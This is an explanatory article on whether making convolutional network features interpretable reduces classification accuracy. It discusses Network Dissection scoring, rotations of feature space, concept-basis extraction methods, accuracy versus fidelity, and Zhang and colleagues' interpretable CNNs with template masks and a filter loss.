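# Feature interpretability and discrimination power in convolutional networks: does explanation cost accuracy?

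## Features, concepts and the kinds of accuracy that explanation can cost

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly to classify images. It takes a photograph and outputs a score for every class it learned in training, such as "sparrow" or "bicycle". In between, it computes many intermediate values, known as features. Feature interpretability is how consistently a feature responds to one thing that people recognise, such as a wheel. Discrimination power is how well the features separate the classes, usually measured by classification accuracy. Since about 2017, several papers have claimed that more of one can mean less of the other. Some of the same researchers have also proposed avoiding this conflict by leaving the network unchanged and attaching an explanation to it after training. Whether there is a conflict, and whether this solution works, depends a good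 deal on what researchers measure.

### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, with three numbers (red, green and blue) for each pixel. The first convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights, often three pixels by three. The network slides each filter across the image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, sums the products, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. The results, called activations, form a new grid called the filter's feature map. A large activation marks a place where the image matched the filter's weights. Researchers also call a filter a unit, a channel or a neuron.

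Each later layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature maps from the layer before it. The maps shrink along the way, so each cell of a late map summarises a large patch of the photograph. Early filters mostly respond to colours and simple textures, while late ones are more likely to respond to objects and their parts.

In many networks the step from the last feature maps to the class scores is short. The network averages each map over all its positions, which leaves one number per filter, and then computes a weighted sum for each class:

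score of class *k* = *w*ₖ₁*a*₁ + *w*ₖ₂*a*₂ + … + *b*ₖ

Here *a*₁ is the average activation of filter 1, *w*ₖ₁ is the weight that class *k* gives to it, and *b*ₖ is a constant. Suppose a wheel filter, a spoke filter and a feather filter have averages of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and the class "bicycle" weights them by 1.5, 0.8 and −1.0, with a constant of 0.2. The bicycle score is 3.0 + 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 3.9. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Older designs put several more layers between the maps and the scores, so their scores are not simple weighted sums of the averages.

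That sum would already be a decent explanation if the filters stood for wheels, spokes and feathers. But training adjusts the weights only to classify labelled images correctly, and it doesn't favour filters that mean something to a person. Many filters have no obvious meaning, though some do. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows examples of a unit that detects table lamps and another that detects bicycle wheels.

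### Why one filter responds to unrelated things

A late filter in an ordinary network may respond to both a cat's head and its leg, an example from *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017). Units that fire for many unrelated features are usually called "polysemantic", as defined in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). The same layer often contains both clean and polysemantic units. In the image classifier InceptionV1, polysemantic units become more common with depth, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). This is a problem because people look for object parts in the deep layers.

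There are at least three candidate causes, reviewed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). One is superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In the smallest case, one number *h* represents two features. Suppose *f*₁ is 1 if the first feature is present and 0 if not, *f*₂ is defined the same way for the second, and the network stores *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A value of 1 then means the first feature is present, −1 the second, and 0 neither. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0. If each feature appears independently in one image out of a hundred, this happens in one image out of ten thousand, so a network can pack rare features together with few errors.

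A second possible cause of polysemantic units is rotation. If one unit represents cat heads (*f*₁) and another represents cat legs (*f*₂), rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes their values to (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2 and (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2. A head alone now raises both units by about 0.71, while a leg alone lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount. Each unit responds to both features, but no information is lost. For example, adding the two values and dividing by √2 recovers the head feature exactly. Polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity, where features are under no pressure to share units.

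The cause matters for the supposed trade-off. If rotation were the only cause, a change of coordinates would give clean features without losing anything. Under superposition, a layer of the same width with one concept per filter would have to leave out some features, which would probably reduce accuracy. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, so theory alone does not settle whether clean features must reduce accuracy.

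### Concepts and explanations

A concept is a visual property that a person can recognise, such as an object part, a texture or a colour, whether or not it has a name. Some definitions are narrower. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, also require that a concept recur across images and bear directly on the prediction, which would normally exclude the blue of the sky behind a bird. Bau and colleagues use a fixed list of labelled objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, and they note that a unit will score badly if it matches something recognisable that is missing from the list.

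Any score for feature interpretability therefore depends on how it is measured. One test compares the area where a filter is active with regions that people have outlined by hand. Another checks whether the filter's strongest response stays at a steady distance from landmarks such as a bird's head and tail. A third checks whether several people describe highlighted patches in the same words. These tests can disagree. A filter that responds to an unremarkable patch of plumage between neck and wing might do well on the landmark test but poorly on the description test, because people have no word for that patch. Even a flawed measure is better than a few attractive pictures, and Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, object to relying on intuition and selected examples.

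Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish two routes to interpretable features. Post-hoc explanation describes what a trained network has learned, while model-based interpretability constrains the model itself so that its workings are easier to understand. The 2017 design by Zhang, Wu and Zhu is model-based. During training, it adds a penalty for each filter in the chosen layers, which is low when the filter responds only to one region of one category of object.

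### The claimed conflict and the reply to it

Murdoch and colleagues give the general reason to expect built-in interpretability to reduce accuracy. A constraint shrinks the set of models that training can reach, and may exclude the best one. For example, the penalty on filters discourages filters that fire repeatedly across an object, on the assumption that repeated patterns are textures. If two species of bird differ mainly in the texture of their feathers, the network loses useful evidence.

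A constraint can also help accuracy when it suits the data. Murdoch and colleagues say that sparsity, which limits a model to a few non-zero parameters, can raise accuracy when only a few signals matter. Whether tying each filter to one part suits photographs in the same way has to be tested.

The claim that interpretability reduces discrimination power has grown stronger as later papers have repeated it. Zhang, Wu and Zhu conceded in 2017 that their design "may decrease the discrimination power a bit". In *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) wrote that interpretability "sometimes conflicts with a high discrimination power". By the end of that year, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* that it "usually even conflicts" with discrimination power. Both 2018 papers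 cite Bau and colleagues in support, but Bau and colleagues claimed only that interpretability is "neither a prerequisite nor an obstacle to discriminative power", which describes the two properties as separate, not conflicting. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024), in *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, still present their network as an attempt to break the trade-off.

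Proponents of post-hoc explanation reply that the network doesn't need to be changed. In the 2018 proposal, a second network, the explainer, translates the unchanged network's features into object parts. In a shortened version of the same paper, Zhang, Yang and Wu (2019) describe this as a way to avoid the "dilemma" between interpretability and discrimination power.

An explanation that leaves a network's weights unchanged also leaves its predictions and accuracy unchanged. This is true even of a useless explanation, such as a program that labels every photograph "wheel". The unchanged accuracy is therefore no evidence of how much information the concepts carry for telling classes apart.

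Any loss then appears in the explanation. Chen and colleagues explicitly treat the gap between the network's score and the explainer's score as the information that their concepts cannot explain. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues likewise describe two competing objectives, since making an explanation match the network more closely can make it harder to understand, and vice versa.

### Four quantities under one name

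Papers on this subject use "accuracy" for at least four different things.

The accuracy of the unchanged network is the share of test images that the original model classifies correctly. A post-hoc explanation cannot lower this accuracy.

Substitution accuracy measures how well a network classifies images when its feature maps are replaced with maps rebuilt from concept scores. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues split a network at a chosen layer into a feature extractor *E* and a classifier *C*, so its prediction for an image *I* is *C*(*E*(*I*)). They then reduce the feature maps to a small number of concept scores with a function *R*, rebuild the maps from those scores with an inverse function *R*′, and pass the rebuilt maps to the same classifier. The prediction becomes *C*(*R*′(*R*(*E*(*I*)))). A fall in accuracy shows that reducing and rebuilding the maps lost something the classifier relied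 on. The fall may slightly overstate that loss, since *C* never trained on rebuilt maps and could make errors because of small distortions that a retrained classifier would learn to ignore.

One can also train a new classifier on the concepts. Sinha and Zhang describe the best-known version, the concept bottleneck, in which one function maps an image to a list of concept scores and another predicts the class from that list alone. Its accuracy shows how well a classifier can predict the class from the concepts, but much less about the original network, because a classifier trained on class labels can use a concept in ways the original never did. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a variant of their explainer with class labels, and for this reason they declined to treat its features as an explanation of the network.

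The accuracy of the features can also be measured on a new task. Bau and colleagues freeze a network, take the activations of its last convolutional layer and fit a linear classifier to them to recognise human actions in photographs. This tests how useful the features are beyond the task the network was trained on. The result depends on the new task chosen, because features that separate kitchens from coasts may be poor at telling one action from another.

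So a paper can truthfully report that its explanation does not reduce the network's accuracy even when substitution accuracy falls. The two figures become the same if the network's final layers are discarded and the approximation is used as the classifier, an option that Zhang, Madumal and colleagues mention. The explanation then describes the working model exactly, and users experience any loss in substitution accuracy.

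### Accuracy and fidelity

None of those four figures measures fidelity, which is how closely an explanation follows the network, whether or not the network is right. Chen and colleagues withhold class labels from their explainer because it is meant to mimic the network even when the network's prediction is wrong.

Suppose that a network and an explanation both classify the same 100 images. The network is right on 90 and the explanation on 88.

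| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 83 | 7 |
| Network wrong | 5 | 5 (same wrong answer on 2) |

The network classifies 90 of the 100 images correctly and the explanation 88, so their accuracies differ by only two points. They agree on 85 images, 83 that both get right and 2 on which they make the same mistake, which gives a fidelity of 85%. On the other 15 images, the explanation accounts for a decision that the network did not make. On five of those, the explanation is right and the network is wrong, which raises the explanation's accuracy but lowers its fidelity. The two accuracies do not determine fidelity, because with 90 and 88 correct, the network and the explanation could agree on anywhere from 78 to 98 images.

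Zhang, Madumal and colleagues define fidelity for classification in this way, as the share of images on which the two models give the same label. They also use a stricter version that sums the absolute differences between the two models' scores and divides by the total size of the original scores. Unlike the label version, it counts errors too small to change the winning class. Neither version can establish that the explanation computes its answer in the same way as the network. Shi and colleagues likewise distinguish between preserving a model's behaviour and reproducing its computation.

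To interpret any experiment on the trade-off, readers need to know which test of interpretability the researchers used, which of the four kinds of accuracy they measured (or whether they measured fidelity instead), and which baseline they used for comparison. Suppose accuracy drops by three points when researchers compress several hundred feature maps into thirty concepts and then reconstruct the maps. The compression alone might account for the entire drop. To attribute the loss to interpretability, the researchers would need to compare the result with that of an equal compression whose thirty components need not be interpretable.

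## Rotating a layer's features without changing the predictions

Bau and colleagues showed in 2017 that a layer can lose most of its interpretable filters while the network's predictions stay exactly the same. To show this, they developed a score for how well a filter matches something people recognise, and later researchers have often used that score or a variant.

### Scoring a filter against labelled pixels

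The score relies on Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. Most labels apply to individual pixels, though scene and texture labels apply to whole images. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

To score a filter, Bau and colleagues run every Broden image through the network and record the filter's activation at every position. They set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed. They then enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call the marked area in image *x* *M*(*x*), and the area that people labelled with a given concept *L*(*x*). The filter's score for that concept is the intersection over union, or IoU:

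IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

The numerator counts pixels in both areas, and the denominator counts pixels in at least one. Both sums run over the images that have labels of the relevant category, such as objects. If the IoU exceeds 0.04, the filter counts as a detector for the concept. A filter that exceeds this threshold for several concepts counts only for the one with the highest IoU. The layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of concepts with at least one detector, so ten dog filters count once.

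The 0.04 cut-off is lenient for small concepts. Suppose a filter marks 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 1,000 pixels, and the two areas share only 77. The union is 1,923 pixels and the IoU is just over 0.04, so the filter counts as a wheel detector even though 92% of what it marks is something else. The cut-off is strict for large concepts. If sky covers 20% of the pixels and a filter marks 0.5% of them, all within the sky, the IoU is only 0.025 and the filter does not count as a sky detector. Bau and colleagues found that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

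The activation threshold is strict because looser ones lead more filters to match generic concepts such as colours, as Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study. With looser thresholds, a filter selective for paintings and another selective for horses both counted as detectors of "brown".

Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. They had trained AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Paid online raters saw 15 images with the patches that most strongly activated one of its filters highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of those patches. At conv5, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. At conv1, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse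 there partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found in that layer.

Even at conv5, raters accepted only 39% of the automatic labels for texture filters, compared with 75% for object filters, according to Zhou and colleagues, though that layer had just 23 texture filters. The check also left out filters for which raters had not accepted a human description, including 62 of the 256 at conv5, so it doesn't measure how often the method gives a confident label to a filter that people find meaningless.

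The gaps in the fixed list of concepts are probably a bigger weakness. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of something missing from Broden. They also mention filters that are too specific. A filter for the legs of wooden stools might overlap too little with the general label "chair" to count as a detector. The number of unique detectors is best read as the number of listed concepts that single filters roughly match.

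### Same predictions, 80% fewer detectors

Before 2017, researchers had some reason to doubt that single filters should be labeled. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random combinations of filters looked just as meaningful as individual ones. The activations at one position in conv5 can be treated as a point in a 256-dimensional space, where each filter is an axis. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, any other set of axes would be about as interpretable as the filters.

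Bau and colleagues tested this by multiplying the layer's output *f*(*x*) by a random 256 × 256 rotation matrix *Q*, which preserves all lengths and angles, to get *r* = *Qf*(*x*). Each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. When they rotated the axes only part of the way, the count fell further as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on scenes and another trained on objects. Both lost many detectors, and the scene network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

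Rotating the features doesn't change the predictions if the rest of the network, *g*, first multiplies the rotated features *r* by the transposed matrix *Q*ᵀ, which undoes the rotation. The output is then *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*) = *g*(*Q*ᵀ*Qf*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)), the same as the original network's. Every image gets the same scores as before, so the accuracy is also the same.

A layer with only two units might produce the activations (2, 0) for a head and (0, 2) for a wheel, and the classifier might weight the units by 1 and −1. We can apply the 45-degree rotation from the earlier example of cat heads and legs to both the activations and the classifier's weights.

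| | Original units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for a head | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Activations for a wheel | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| Classifier weights | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Score for a head | 2 | 2 |
| Score for a wheel | −2 | −2 |

The scores are unchanged, but the second unit now responds equally to heads and wheels, so it is no longer a wheel detector. The first unit is still most active for heads, so it might still count as a head detector. With 256 units, each new unit mixes far more than two old ones, so a clean detector is much less likely to survive.

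Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to use randomly rotated features without being given *Q*ᵀ to undo the rotation. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet that classified 50.3% of scenes correctly, then retrained its last three layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original features and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. The 0.2-point gap between the two training runs is probably noise.

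Equal accuracy is therefore not evidence of equal interpretability, since two layers can support identical predictions while one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. A unit's top images can also be a poor guide to how well it detects a concept. Zhou and colleagues found a head detector in the rotated layer whose top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the original head filter.

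Bau and colleagues started with filters that already matched many concepts and then scrambled them. Anyone who knows *Q* can reverse that without changing the predictions, but an ordinary layer with confusing filters may not be a scrambled version of a clean one. The result therefore doesn't show that researchers can always gain interpretability without losing accuracy. Under superposition, for instance, a layer has more concepts than axes, so no rotation can give each concept its own axis. Rotation also preserves angles, so it can't put two concepts on separate axes unless their directions are perpendicular.

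A normal AlexNet filter never has a negative output, because the network replaces negative results with zero, but rotated units often do. The rotated network is an AlexNet with an extra step, and ordinary training would not have produced it. The replacement with zero acts on each filter separately, so the original axes already differ from other directions, which may be part of the reason training favours them. The rotation experiment shows that the alignment between filters and concepts is unusual, but it does not show what causes it.

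### Batch normalisation and wider layers

Batch normalisation, a standard training technique, may have a similar effect to a random rotation. It rescales each unit's activations during training to control their average and spread, which usually speeds up learning. When Bau and colleagues added it to the scene-trained AlexNet, top-1 accuracy (the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct) rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell sharply. They suggest that rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

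The fall in detectors is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, because three networks trained without batch normalisation from different random starts had similar numbers of detectors. Although AlexNet gained half a point of accuracy while losing most of its interpretable filters, this doesn't establish a trade-off between the two, because ResNet, which also uses batch normalisation, had the most unique detectors of the architectures in the study. When AlexNet was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, its accuracy fell to 49.2%, and it had fewer object detectors but more texture detectors.

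Widening a network's layers can add unique detectors without lowering accuracy. Bau and colleagues tripled the number of conv5 filters in AlexNet from 256 to 768, removed the layers after conv5, and computed the class scores directly from averaged feature maps. This network had many more unique detectors than the standard AlexNet but was 0.5 points less accurate. Zhou and colleagues then built a second version in which they also tripled the number of filters in the earlier convolutional layers, except the first. It too had many more detectors, and it was about 0.5 points more accurate than the standard network.

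Neither design isolates the effect of width, since both also removed the later layers. A wider layer has more chances to match the concepts on the list, a bias that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. But when they increased conv5 to 1,024 and then 2,048 filters, the number of unique concepts barely rose.

### Searching for an interpretable rotation

If a random rotation can make a layer's units harder to interpret, a well-chosen one might make them easier to interpret. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) look for such a rotation in a trained network, without changing its weights and without using concept labels during the search. The rotation gives a new basis, or set of axes, for the same feature space.

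A small patch of an image usually shows very few of all possible concepts, so in a good set of axes, each patch should strongly activate only a few axes. The search method uses this to find such a set. It gives every axis a threshold, which turns the axis into a detector with an output between 0 and 1, and then adjusts the axes and thresholds to satisfy four conditions.

The first condition is sparsity, measured by dividing a patch's detector outputs by their sum and calculating the entropy. The entropy is 0 if only one detector responds and 2 bits if four respond equally. Low entropy alone is not enough, because outputs of (0.3, 0, 0, 0) also have an entropy of 0, although no detector responds strongly. The method therefore also rewards high outputs from the leading detectors, penalises detectors that rarely fire, and favours a wide margin between patches that activate a detector and those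 that do not. Without the penalty on inactive detectors, the new axes had less total overlap with labelled concepts than the original filters did.

Doumanoglou and colleagues keep the axes perpendicular because they treat concepts such as "car" and "red" as independent. If the angle between those two axes were less than 90 degrees, evidence for a car would also count as evidence for red. They concede that this reasoning does not cover concepts that tend to occur together, such as cars and car wheels. As a check, they trained 660 detectors with concept labels in the 512-dimensional feature spaces of two networks. The average angles between pairs were 85.7 and 88.2 degrees. This is weak support, because random directions in 512 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, typically within 2 or 3 degrees of 90. The smallest angle was only 45.5 degrees, so at least some concepts overlapped considerably.

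Doumanoglou and colleagues compare sets of axes using two IoU-based scores that avoid a fixed cut-off. *S*¹ counts the detectors whose IoU is above a cut-off and averages this count over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, which equals the sum of the detectors' IoUs. *S*² counts unique labels in the same way, so it equals the sum of the best IoU for each label. Suppose two tree detectors have IoUs of 0.10 and 0.06, and a car detector has 0.08. Then *S*¹ is 0.24 and *S*² is 0.18, because *S*² leaves out the weaker tree detector.

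*Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) added a condition that involves the network's predictions. For each patch, the method removes just enough of every detected concept to bring its detector to the decision boundary. It then passes the altered features through the rest of the frozen network and rewards axes that make the resulting prediction as uncertain as possible. The idea is that a network should no longer classify a scene as a park once the trees, benches and people are removed.

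The table compares the original filters with both methods. The last row for each of the two ResNets gives the total number of unique detectors at Bau and colleagues' cut-off of 0.04, summed across concept types.

| Network and training task | Measure | Original filters | 2023 method | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, scenes | *S*¹ | 35.5 | 60.9 | 69.4 |
| | *S*² | 18.3 | 28.4 | 31.5 |
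| | Unique detectors | 201 | 201 | 221 |
| VGG16, objects | *S*¹ | 34.7 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| | *S*² | 11.9 | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| ResNet50, actions | *S*¹ | 90.8 | 124.7 | 131.7 |
| | *S*² | 16.2 | 18.5 | 26.9 |
| | Unique detectors | 197 | 203 | 250 |

On ResNet18, the 2023 method increased *S*² by more than half. Its detectors matched their concepts more closely, but by the original count it detected no more concepts than before. The 2024 method detected 20 more concepts on ResNet18 and 53 more on ResNet50. Neither method changed *S*² much on VGG16, so the benefit of a new rotation seems to depend heavily on the network.

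Some of the improvement may not come from the rotation, because Doumanoglou and colleagues used learned thresholds for the new axes but kept Bau and colleagues' top-0.5% rule for the original filters. A fairer control would give the original filters learned thresholds too. Doumanoglou and colleagues also used concept labels to choose the 2024 method's settings for ResNet18 and VGG16, although the search itself needs no labels. The ResNet50 result is more convincing on this point because they reused the ResNet18 settings without further tuning.

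The 2023 paper also compares the rotated axes with axes learned from concept labels. The label-trained axes did much better on *S*² for ResNet18, partly because there was one for each of 660 concepts, whereas the rotation had only 512 axes and often used several for the same concept. The rotation did better on *S*¹, where such duplicates raise the score.

A full rotation does not reduce discrimination power, for the same reason as in the two-unit example. A harder test would keep only the axes that match a concept, discard the rest and measure the network's accuracy. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 paper reports this. By the 0.04 rule, 484 of the 512 axes from the 2024 method on ResNet18 matched a concept, so the test would discard only 28. It is unknown how much the classifier relies on those 28, or on the parts of the other 484 that are unrelated to their labels.

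### Beyond rotation

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) drop the requirement that the axes be perpendicular and learn two directions for each concept. The encoding direction is how the features change when the concept becomes stronger, and the decoding direction is the set of weights used to compute the concept's strength from the features. The two directions are identical under a rotation but have to differ when concepts overlap.

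Suppose "car" has the encoding direction (1, 0) and "red" has (0.6, 0.8). A patch with strength 2 for car and 1 for red has the features 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Weighting these features by car's encoding direction gives 2.6, which is too high because red contributes 0.6. The weights (1, −0.75) give 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct strength. These weights are perpendicular to red's encoding direction, so red does not affect the result.

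On a ResNet18 trained on scenes, 512 such pairs detected up to 269 different concepts, compared with 204 for the original filters. The components from principal component analysis, which rotates the axes towards the directions of greatest variation, detected only 63. Using all 512 components is a full rotation and loses no information, so this non-random rotation also greatly changes interpretability while leaving discrimination power the same.

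Doumanoglou and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on Broden's labels. They took the 100 images on which each detector was most confident, cropped the relevant areas and measured the average distance between the crops in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model that places similar images close together. A smaller distance suggests a more consistent concept. The distance was 6.7 for the new detectors, 7.0 for the original filters and 7.5 for the principal components. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due only to which concepts Broden includes.

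A possible disadvantage of the new directions is that they affected the predictions less consistently. Doumanoglou and colleagues shifted the features along each direction and recorded whether this consistently raised or lowered the probability of each class. On a scale from 0 (no consistent effect) to 1, the original ResNet18 filters averaged 0.69, the principal components 0.74 and the new directions 0.61 to 0.63. The researchers describe interpretability as "somewhat negatively correlated" with influence, and suggest that less interpretable directions may capture complex interactions.

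The evidence for this is weak. On three of the other four networks, the new directions had influence scores within 0.01 of the original filters' scores, and on VGG16 they were more influential, at 0.90 to 0.91 against 0.87. The influence score also does not measure accuracy. A network can classify well using many concepts that each have a small effect, so a low average for single directions does not imply that the concepts together carry less information about the class.

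Another option is to add units. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that finds filters responding to several concepts and splits each into filters that respond to only one. Unlike a rotation, this lets a layer have more single-concept units than it originally had filters, as superposition would require.

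## Training filters to respond to one object part

Zhang and colleagues train each filter in the top layers of their interpretable CNN to respond to one part of one kind of object, without needing part labels. This changes the network itself, whereas rotating a layer or splitting its units gives a new description of a finished network. In the experiments, accuracy fell on some tasks and rose on others, and it is hard to attribute either change to the interpretability of the filters.

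### Templates and the mask layer

If a filter detects a single part, its feature map should have one peak, wherever the part happens to be in the photograph, and little else. Zhang and colleagues wrote down the ideal map for every position the peak could take, so a map with *n* × *n* cells has *n*² of these templates. A cell that lies *d* steps from the peak, counting horizontal and vertical steps, has the value

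*t* = τ × max(1 − 4*d*/*n*, −1)

where τ is a small positive constant. On an 8 × 8 map this gives τ at the peak, half of τ one step away, zero two steps away, and negative values beyond that, down to −τ. One extra template has −τ in every cell and represents an image without the part.

The mask layer uses the templates to remove activations far from the strongest one in each map. For every image, the network finds the filter's strongest activation, takes the template centred there, multiplies the map by it cell by cell and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose an 8 × 8 map has an activation of 10 on a cat's head and 8 on its leg, four steps away. The mask reduces the 8 to zero, and the next layer receives only the activations on the head and its immediate surroundings. The network applies masks both in training and in use. Because the class of a new photograph is unknown, the network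 never uses the all-negative template as a mask, so a cat-head filter passes on its strongest response even when the picture shows a sheep.

### The filter loss

The mask discards a second peak but doesn't discourage the filter from producing one. For that, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for each filter to the training objective:

Loss = −MI(*X*; *T*) = −Σ *p*(*T*) Σ *p*(*x*|*T*) log [*p*(*x*|*T*) / *p*(*x*)]

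The outer sum runs over the templates *T* and the inner sum over the filter's feature maps *x*. MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature map reduces uncertainty about which template applies. To get *p*(*x*|*T*), one multiplies the map and the template cell by cell, adds up the products, takes the exponential of the total, and divides it by the sum of these exponentials over all maps. A map that fits one template much better than the others keeps the loss low.

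The same loss can be rewritten as three terms:

Loss = −*H*(*T*) + *H*(*T*′|*X*) + Σ *p*(*T*⁺, *x*) *H*(*T*⁺|*X* = *x*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the first term is a constant. The second term is a category entropy, in which *T*′ has only two values, "the part is present" and "the part is absent". It is low when the map clearly shows whether the image belongs to the filter's category. *T*⁺ is the set of templates with a peak, so the last term is a spatial entropy, which is low when the map clearly shows where the part is. A filter that responds equally to a cat's left and right eyes fits two templates equally well and has a spatial entropy of about 1 bit. If it responds only to the left eye, the entropy is close to 0, so the loss favours separate filters for the two eyes.

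Each filter's category is the one whose images activate it most. For those images, the filter loss pushes the filter's map towards the template centred on the map's current peak. For all other images, it pushes the map towards the all-negative template. The usual classification loss also pushes the filter towards whatever helps to distinguish the classes. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the study, reduces the weight of the filter loss as training goes on, so that it matters most early on.

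### Two measures of a part detector

Zhang and colleagues modified four older networks, AlexNet and three versions of VGG. In each, they made the top convolutional layer interpretable and inserted a second interpretable layer above it. They left out residual networks, whose shortcuts between layers mix the patterns of different filters. The test images came from three collections in which people had marked the body parts of animals.

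Their first measure, part interpretability, applies the overlap score of Bau and colleagues to each body part in each image, and counts an intersection over union above 0.2 as a hit. Then

*P*(*f*, *k*) = share of the images containing part *k* in which filter *f* hits it

*P*(*f*) = the highest *P*(*f*, *k*) over all parts

and the layer's score is the average of *P*(*f*) over its filters. On VOC Part, a collection with six kinds of animal, the score rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16 and from 0.348 to 0.654 for AlexNet. VGG-S improved less, from 0.257 to 0.390. These networks each recognised a single animal. A VGG-16 trained to distinguish all six rose from 0.723 to 0.897.

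These are large gains, but the measure is fairly forgiving. Each animal has only four or five parts, with the eyes, ears and nose merged into "head". A filter can also hit both the head and the torso in the same image without lowering its score, so a high-scoring filter reliably finds some part but may still respond to others. Zhang and colleagues compute the score after the mask has reduced each map to one compact patch, so some of the gain could come from the mask trimming the region they compare with the labelled part. Neither version of the study gives a score for the mask on its own.

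The second measure, location instability, asks whether the filter's peak keeps a steady distance from known landmarks. The distance in image *I* is

*d* = ‖landmark − peak‖ / √(*w*² + *h*²)

where *w* and *h* are the image's width and height. The filter's instability for that landmark is the standard deviation of *d* over the 100 images with the strongest responses. A layer's score averages this over all filters and landmarks.

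For example, four images might each measure 300 by 400 pixels, with a diagonal of 500 pixels. One filter peaks 100, 110, 90 and 100 pixels from the animal's head. Dividing by the diagonal gives *d* values of 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.014. Another filter peaks 50, 200, 100 and 250 pixels away, so its *d* values are 0.10, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.158. The first filter could be a shoulder detector, while the second is probably responding to several things.

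This measure works for parts that have no name, and it doesn't require estimating the size of the region that a filter responds to, which is difficult. But it assumes a fairly rigid body, and Zhang and colleagues admit that it would fail for a snake. A useless filter that always peaked in the middle of the picture could also look stable if the animals were all cropped in a similar way, and the published comparisons don't show what such a filter would score.

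### The mask without the loss

The longer study includes two controls that the original lacked. One is an ordinary network with one more ordinary layer, to match the layer added to the interpretable network. The other has the mask but not the filter loss. The table gives location instability (lower is better) for networks that recognise a single VOC Part animal.

| Network | Ordinary | Extra ordinary layer | Mask only | Mask and filter loss |
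|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |

In an image with a 500-pixel diagonal, VGG-16's improvement from 0.139 to 0.096 reduces the typical spread from about 70 pixels to 48. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the mask and the extra layer. The filter loss, the method's main mathematical component, makes no visible difference here, and VGG-16 does slightly better without it.

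The extra layer alone sometimes accounts for much of the improvement. On CUB200, a collection of bird photographs, VGG-16's instability fell from 0.137 to 0.097 with an ordinary extra layer and to 0.076 with the full method, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the extra layer rather than from interpretable filters.

The loss has more effect in the first of VGG-16's two interpretable layers than in the top one. In the first layer, instability on VOC Part was 0.139 for ordinary filters, 0.134 with the mask only and 0.126 with both mask and loss. On 30 animals from the ILSVRC image recognition competition, the figures were 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118. A likely reason the layers differ is that a mask can't move the peak of its own map, since it gives that peak the highest weight. The top layer's filters, however, receive maps that a mask has already cut down to one patch each, which probably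 steadies their peaks whether or not they have a loss of their own.

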